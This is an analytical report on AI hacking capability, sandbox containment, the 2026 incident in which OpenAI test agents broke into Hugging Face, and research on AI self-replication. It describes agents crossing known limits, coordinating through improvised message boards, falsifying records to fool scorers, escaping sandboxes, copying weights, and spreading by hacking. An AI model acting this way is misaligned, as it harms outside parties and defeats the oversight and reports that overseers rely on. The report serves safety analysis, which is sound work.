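OpenAI built the recent version of ExploitBench because it suspected that models had seen the older flaws, or discussions of them, in training. Both scores dropped sharply on the new version, possibly because its flaws are harder as well as less familiar. Either way, a perfect score on the old test was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar systems. Astra's lead also grew, to seven times Sol's score, and during the test Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had deliberately included.

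FrontierCyber is closer to real hacking, because the targets are products that people use and the testers do not know in advance whether a way in exists. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular sorts its challenges by expected difficulty, but Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra solved 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Expert judgments of difficulty may therefore be a weak basis for predicting what a model can do, although neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

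### A network with no planted way in

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a long series of steps. The AI Security Institute's earlier ranges were small, undefended company networks with a vulnerable route built in. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In the spring, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

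The institute's Zero Energy range was meant to remain unsolved for longer than it did. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a route through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November before its release, solved the range in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

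Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution:

- The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it.
- It had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. In effect, they began with a foothold already inside the network.
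- The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards.

The lack of defenders may be the most important of these. In Irregular's tests, Astra improved on Sol in almost every area except evasion, where it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. A model that can take over an unwatched network might be caught quickly if defenders were monitoring it.

Testers also disagree about the hardest targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case Astra ran its own code in the browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main defences. In separate expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. The AI Security Institute thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating. I think the rating is reasonable, since a model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions, but it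 does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

### Why skill weakens containment

A sandbox is itself a computer system, built from the kinds of software that a hacking model is good at breaking. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the Linux kernel of the machine they run on. ExploitGym's kernel tasks require an agent to gain control of a kernel and escape a sandbox in the process, and GPT-5.5 solved 22 of them in May. Containment can therefore weaken when a developer uses the same sandbox for a new model that is better at hacking.

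Sandbox escape is a particular problem in hacking tests, where the model works without its usual safeguards. The better the model is at hacking, the less the developer can rely on the sandbox to contain it during the test. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July got out by exploiting a zero-day in OpenAI's package service. Siddik sensibly concludes that a test environment is part of the security boundary and needs testing too. Chemical or biological knowledge does not create the same difficulty, because knowing how to make a toxin does not help a model escape the computer it is tested on.

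OpenAI has largely accepted the point. After the July incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It did not restart one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* says that the danger of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as release.

Still, growing skill has not been the main reason for escapes so far. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic means, such as passwords or keys that somebody had left exposed. Better routine security would have prevented many of these cases. A developer can also have a model search its sandbox for flaws before the real test, although the developer would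 then be relying on the model to report everything it found.

Developers could also train models not to attack the sandbox. In the test that OpenAI built after July, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement may not carry over to other situations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in other evaluations, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

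### Physical disconnection

The simplest way to contain a model that can break software barriers is to unplug its network cable. However good the model is at hacking, it cannot use a connection that does not exist. The argument about skill and containment is therefore much weaker than it first appears, because it applies only to software barriers.

Disconnection is awkward in practice. A frontier model runs on many specialised chips, so the developer would have to isolate all of them, not just the virtual computer where the agent works. Staff would still have to bring software in and take results out, and they can make mistakes or deliberately help somebody steal the model. These problems may be tolerable for a test lasting a few days, but they are more serious when a company is training a general-purpose agent, which has to learn to use the internet at some point.

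Developers may also object that an isolated test is unrealistic. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) points out that ExploitGym's designers let agents download standard software packages. Without them, an agent may fail because it lacks a tool that any real attacker could get in seconds. The developer would then underestimate the model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

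Zero Energy is good evidence that testers can overcome much of this problem. The institute kept internet access off throughout, and the test still revealed more about the models than its earlier ranges had. Testers can copy software packages into a closed network beforehand and can put human defenders there too. The institute plans to add active defences to its ranges. Tests can therefore be both realistic and isolated for many purposes, but someone has to fund the building work. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time they were tested on it.

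### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Software owners can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Even the modest agents of 2025 found 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches during the work on *CyberGym*. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), scores agents on both finding and fixing flaws, partly to encourage defensive uses.

The effect on real software has been large. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, describes technology companies that now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

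A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. Experts have written such proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, but it took them years. Proving that a program has no memory errors also doesn't stop an attacker who gets a password from an employee. But if AI makes proofs easier to write, they could leave even a very capable hacker with fewer flaws to find.

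Companies restrict access to their best hacking models to give defenders a head start. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, and OpenAI does so through a programme called Daybreak. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviewed and repaired code but refused to write demonstration exploits. OpenAI planned to give approved defenders a less restricted version through Daybreak Blue.

These programmes can also shut out people who urgently need help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Willison argues that such restrictions may leave everyone less safe. That seems too strong as a general conclusion. Companies could reduce the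 problem by approving likely defenders before an emergency.

The head start may also be short. The AI Security Institute estimated that in 2025, models with openly available weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and that the gap had since narrowed. The institute did not know whether open models would match the later jump in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

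Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker who breaks something on the target network can usually try again, but a hospital cannot let an agent rewrite its systems without checking that they still work. A fix also has no effect until someone installs it, and many organisations are slow to do so.

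As late as 3 November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap open models and existing hacking software to exploit known weaknesses. AI seems to be helping criminals attack faster and at greater scale, but there is little sign yet that they are using it for the kind of original research that Astra carried out in Zero Energy. Defenders are probably ahead in finding new flaws for now, partly because the companies with the best models have chosen to give them access first.

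## Harm done during development: incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. This is the most fully documented public case of an unreleased model harming outsiders. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let independent researchers read what the agents wrote as they worked.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The behaviour that led to the break-in had started two months earlier, during ordinary training.

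### Early signs

On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the internal service from which agents fetched software packages, but the attack failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the same service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board.

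By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the service. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the agents kept using the board. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company began training a new "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. This model also had access to the service and could read what earlier agents had left there. Willison reconstructed the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

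On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the service late on 4 July. On 5 July, investigators found that somebody had administrator-level control of the service, and that it had a user account that should not have existed. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the service with a clean copy. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that agents were cooperating through a message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

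OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is the most troubling, because staff found the behaviour, understood roughly what it was, and judged it tolerable in a hacking test, a judgement that a more sensitive alarm would not have changed.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents in the new tests reached the internet on 8 July, and later that day they set up another message board. On 10 July, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts and posted them for the others.

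The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July. Agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers that run as one system). They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories.

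Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know whose model the system used.

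OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert warned of unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the intrusion had ended.

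OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Given the later technical report, this appears to overstate OpenAI's role. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems, and OpenAI found out while investigating a separate set of attacks on its own infrastructure. Those attacks, which triggered the alert of 19 July, played no part in the break-in. Some of them came from another unreleased model, related to the Astra model that OpenAI was preparing.

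### Scale, duration and damage

Published accounts say the attack lasted either two and a half or four and a half days. Both figures come from Hugging Face. The longer one covers all the actions the company recovered, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The shorter one covers only the time the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, after they had spent about two days using other people's computers to prepare the attack. Hugging Face's report at first blurred this distinction, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected the wording. OpenAI's account starts a day before Hugging Face's, when the agents got onto the internet.

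Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The count is incomplete because it comes from logs on one outside computer that the agents used as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

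METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

The damage was smaller than one might expect from these numbers. According to the Hugging Face summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages. An employee who worked on its report told Forlini that the agents used a setting that only simulates the result whenever they issued a destructive command to the company's cloud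 systems.

Still, as Dubach points out, the figure of five datasets understates how far the agents got. They also reached an internal database and a file of 136 secret keys, and for a time they had permission to change some of Hugging Face's code. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials across its systems. The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of four other online services.

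Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Schneier also suggested that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

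### A model OpenAI never meant to release

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, took part in the attack, but METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research prototype. OpenAI says it trained the prototype for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and that it is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small number of staff used the prototype, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

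OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that training had encouraged unwanted behaviour as well as the persistence and collaboration that help a model do long tasks. In one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

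Training can encourage this behaviour because the scoring program checks the result and not how the agent got it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so training rewarded it.

OpenAI had also trained the prototype while the message board was in use and the route to the internet was open. Replacing the package service on 6 July erased the messages, but not anything the model had already learned from using them. This probably helps explain why new agents rebuilt the board so quickly.

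ExploitGym gave the agents many opportunities to act on these habits. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of its 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Many of those may be impossible, and a less persistent model might have given up on them. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to take part.

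By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the weights of the prototype and its close relatives and reported that it had shut down all work using them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down. The company encrypted the files and kept them in restricted storage. The late discovery shows that a developer can lose track of copies of a model even when it is looking for them on its own computers.

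### What the agents wrote

METR investigated with Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI across three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, and the contents of the message board. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

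That is unusually good access, but OpenAI set the limits. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the company handled the incident, so it can't be used to judge whether the decision to let the tests continue was reasonable. The researchers could not run the prototype themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it.

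A less obvious weakness is that METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because no human could read so much material in six days. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when one transcript showed an agent submitting a malicious code change under an innocent title, they did not clearly describe this as deceptive. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied deliberately. Any bias in the findings therefore probably favours the attackers.

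METR found that most of the agents were looking for information about the program that would score them. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both earlier concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, around 60% were mainly looking for information about the scoring program, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

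The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer by the permitted method, so they looked for a way to make answers obtained by a forbidden method seem legitimate. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking anybody.

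The agents' instructions were clear that only the assigned flaw counted, and the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% of them joined in.

A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the agent that suggested it dropped the idea. It is odd that agents taking part in a large break-in would refuse to email a request for access. They seem to have treated some limits as binding and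 others as negotiable, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than if they had obeyed the rules or generally disregarded them.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, while others posted their concerns on the message board.

The agents tried to conceal things, mostly from the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done, and all the examples METR found were small experiments. Agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, which is mildly reassuring, but a technique that fools a scoring program could also mislead a human who relies on the same records.

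Some agents that were close to the end of their allotted work volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help other agents. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Testing one agent at a time would probably not reveal such cooperation, even with the same model.

### Other cases in 2026

Other developers have reported smaller incidents. The Chinese technology company Alibaba described an agent called ROME that diverted some of the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency during training. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks did not require it. As at OpenAI, general security software gave the first warning, rather than anyone watching the training, and staff initially suspected an ordinary security problem.

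In April, Anthropic described a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The posting was the incident, because the escape was a requested test of the model's ability.

In the same week as its admission about Hugging Face, OpenAI described the long-running model whose internal use it had paused. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot made their own disclosures in July and August, and OpenAI halted a training run in September.

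These incidents vary in seriousness, but some behaviour recurs. For example, METR notes that other companies' agents have also reportedly improvised message boards.

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the developers. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of which models are safest.

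### Faulty tests or models that knowingly crossed limits

Dubach argues that the Hugging Face incident was mainly a failure of engineering, and quite an ordinary one. OpenAI gave a capable system tools, plenty of time and a connection that it could misuse, and switched off some of the safeguards. He adds that a developer can use a prompt to tell a model to stay inside a boundary, but only something like a network rule can enforce it.

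This explains how the agents got out and why the trouble centred on impossible tasks. It also fits OpenAI's finding that such attacks are far rarer in the finished product's setup. It suggests a straightforward remedy, which is to run tests with no route to the internet. Such a test could not have harmed Hugging Face, whatever the agents' goals.

The other reading is that training had produced models that recognised a limit and crossed it when that seemed useful, and that the faulty test merely gave them the opportunity. This explains why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds, which a faulty test alone does not. The rise in probing during training and the speed with which agents joined the attack also support this reading.

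The agents wrote that they would continue, and then they did. Their actions are evidence beyond their written reasoning, which may not show what really drives a model's behaviour. Dubach sensibly treats agents' reports about themselves as leads that need such evidence. Knowing that something is forbidden does not imply hostility, and nothing in the record suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

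The nine-in-ten figure applies only to agents on the board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Most had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, and there they met hundreds of others breaking the rules. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten agents in general would join an attack if they got the chance.

OpenAI combines the two readings, blaming a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. The individual causes are convincing, but "rare" is doubtful. Impossible tasks had already led agents to attack the package service and leave messages for one another in May, and a different model attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. Human judgement should also be listed as a cause, because staff could have stopped the tests on 27 June and again before 7 July.

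What a developer should do next depends on which explanation is right. If only the test setup had been at fault, OpenAI could have fixed it and kept training the same model. Instead it locked the prototype away and stopped work on the models derived from it, which suggests it thought something was wrong with the model too.

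## Self-replication: AI that can copy itself and keep running

OpenAI could lock its prototype away because, as far as anyone knows, every copy was on computers the company controlled. A developer may not be able to do that with a model that can copy itself elsewhere. Self-replication means that an AI system produces a working copy of itself, including its weights, in another process or on another machine. In autonomous replication, the system also obtains the computers and money it needs and survives attempts to remove it.

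People use "self-replicating AI" for achievements of very different difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are:

1. **Copying files on instruction.** An agent duplicates the folder that holds its weights and code because somebody told it to.
2. **Starting a working copy on the same machine.** The agent also installs and launches the copy, which has to run without help from the original.
3. **Moving to another machine.** The agent transfers the weights to a second computer, copes with whatever hardware and software it finds there, and starts the copy.
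4. **Obtaining computers and money.** Nobody provides the second computer, so the agent has to rent one or break into one.
5. **Surviving removal.** The copies keep running, or replace themselves, while other people try to shut them down.

An ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads between machines without human help, can already complete most of these steps. It breaks into the computers it runs on, so it needs no money, and it survives as long as it infects machines faster than people clean them. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

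A worm relies on fixed exploits, though, so patching stops it. The patch for WannaCry's flaw had been available for months when it spread. A large model could look for a different way into each machine and fix a failed installation. However, it needs specialised chips and may take up more than 100 gigabytes, whereas almost any computer can run a worm.

### The Fudan University experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models could launch working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 (the version with 70 billion weights) succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) in 9 of 10.

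Each model worked as an agent with access to a command line, and its starting folder contained its own code and weights. The surrounding software prompted it to note what was still missing and plan three steps ahead. The instruction was to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", with no explanation of how. The machine had eight powerful chips, enough to run two copies at once. A trial succeeded only if the copy had the same functions as the original and kept running without depending on it.

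Some failures were quite basic. In three trials, Llama never found a workable approach. For example, it failed to account for the copy needing its own running model, or it launched a dummy program in the model's place. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model as a possible source of interference with the new one, which ended the agent's run.

Pan and colleagues also demonstrated two situations that sound more alarming. In one, an agent copied itself just before a shutdown, but only because a person had added code that detected the shutdown and prompted the agent to replicate. In the other, an agent got its copy to make a further copy, because the researchers had told it to pass on the instruction to replicate.

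In a follow-up in March 2025, the same group tested 32 models ten times each. This time the agent had to copy itself to a separate simulated device that it could access. Pan, Dai and colleagues report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that eleven of the models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion weights.

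Both papers contrast these results with the reassuring assessments that OpenAI and Google had published. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the tests were different. The companies had mostly scored their models on separate skills that replication would require, while the Fudan agents had a single task and started with their files, a suitable machine and access to it.

Pan and colleagues argue that replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", since the agent has to find out what the target device lacks, install it, and leave behind a service that can accept new instructions. This is their reply to the objection that copying your own files and starting a program is an ordinary programming task, much like the model installations that engineers do every day and nobody considers dangerous.

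Both sides are partly right. The failures show that the task took some skill, at least for the models of 2024, but it is a skill that customers want. A coding agent that can install any model can presumably install its own, so passing this test does not distinguish dangerous models from useful ones. An agent that could take over a machine nobody had offered it, and keep control of it, would be more worrying.

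### Testing the harder skills separately

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the steps an AI would need to take to replicate itself. For instance, an agent may have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

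The models were best at obtaining money and computers. They struggled to install themselves on the new computers and to keep their access, although the Fudan experiments had made installation look fairly easy. The difficulty probably depends a lot on how much the testers set up beforehand.

High scores on separate tests also overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole sequence. If replication took ten steps and an agent succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would complete all ten only 35% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

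### Replication by hacking

In the spring of 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether an AI agent could break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model that needs only one data-centre chip, also reached 33%.

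These percentages leave out attempts that the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops to 72% and GPT-5.4 to 15%. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead of themselves, because Palisade could use them only through their developers' online services and did not have their weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another model on a server it has hacked, though it could presumably do the same with its own weights if it had access to them.

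The Qwen models copied themselves to other machines. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The run took 2 hours 41 minutes and needed only a single instruction at the start. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out, crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in the same region. Police would find it much harder to work across those borders.

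The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences and suitable chips, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that an agent can reach, break into and run a model on. Experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control on their own.

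Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an experimental worm that needed fewer chips because infected machines shared them. Infected machines with a suitable chip ran an open model. The others ran only the light software around the model and sent their queries to a machine running it. In 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines in a week and went through as many as seven generations.

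The worm also read published security advice and used it to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. This is an advance on WannaCry, because fixing one flaw would not have stopped the new worm. However, the researchers had planted weaknesses in all the machines. Many of the copies also relied on the few machines that ran the model, so defenders could have disabled them by finding those machines.

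### Spreading to cheap devices

Anthropic researchers have tested whether a model could run without data-centre chips. They split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about half an hour for a 500-word answer. In a separate test, a model with 9 billion weights got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, as Zhou and Freeman report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026).

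They then tested the full copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

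Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects this and similar criticisms. Kurtzer is largely right about the test on eight machines. The imitation devices let anyone in without a password. GLM-5.2 directed everything from a separate server because the devices were too small to run it, and it installed a much weaker model on them. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

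Zhou and Freeman have shown that the parts exist, but nobody has yet shown a small model doing the whole job from inside a TV box. An AI worm that spread through such devices would also gain little computing power. A criminal network called Kimwolf once controlled more than two million cheap devices. If a worm took over that many and ran each copy on a group of fifteen, it could run about 133,000 copies. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) gives their combined power as roughly that of 40 H100s, the data-centre chip that Palisade used for its largest model. A small company can rent that many. The worm's advantage would be that no single owner could switch it off.

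Ordinary malware has hijacked household devices for years, and Bonifacic, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), considers the threat less novel than it seems. A worm would be new if it could work out how to run on a device its author had never seen.

### Whether a model would try

All these agents copied something because a person had told them to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication by the end of 2025.

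Researchers have provoked models into trying to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. Air and colleagues also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running.

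That pressure is fairly realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of a service that the agent may need. An agent in that test could start extra copies just to complete its task, without any goal of surviving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also crossed limits to complete an assigned task. The lack of spontaneous attempts is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially for agents trained to be persistent.

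### Rogue replication and the arithmetic of growth

METR calls the most serious version "rogue replication", in which agents outside anyone's control would get money and computers, use them to run more copies, and hide from the authorities. In a November 2024 analysis archived by Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. METR also thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down well-hidden groups of them, according to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

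Whether a population of copies grows depends on two rates. Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies each day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after *t* days is

N₀ × (1 + b − d)ᵗ

The population grows if *b* is greater than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. With *b* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.15, it grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If defenders raise *d* to 0.25, it shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about the same time. The table starts from 100 copies and keeps *b* at 0.20.

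| Removed each day | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 432 | 8,073 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 21 | 1 |

Defenders therefore need only keep removing copies slightly faster than new ones appear, and do not have to find every copy at once. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues quote. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm doubled a little more than four times in a week, though on a network full of planted weaknesses. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to double every few days.

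Neither rate would stay constant for long. Copies hosted on hacked machines eventually run out of easy targets. Suppose *b* starts at 0.20 and falls in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines still free, while *d* stays at 0.15. Growth then stops once the copies occupy a quarter of those machines, because *b* has fallen to three quarters of 0.20, which equals *d*. A larger population is also easier to notice, which should raise *d*. The copies might change over time, and that could alter both rates.

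Copies that run on rented computers are limited by cost instead. Palisade's largest Qwen model needs two H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. One copy costs $120 to $192 a day, and the 8,073 copies in the table would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million a day. Each copy would have to earn its rent, by work or by crime, and get the money to a cloud provider without raising suspicion. Providers could tighten their identity checks, but the agents would only have to look like some of the huge number of legitimate customers who rent chips.

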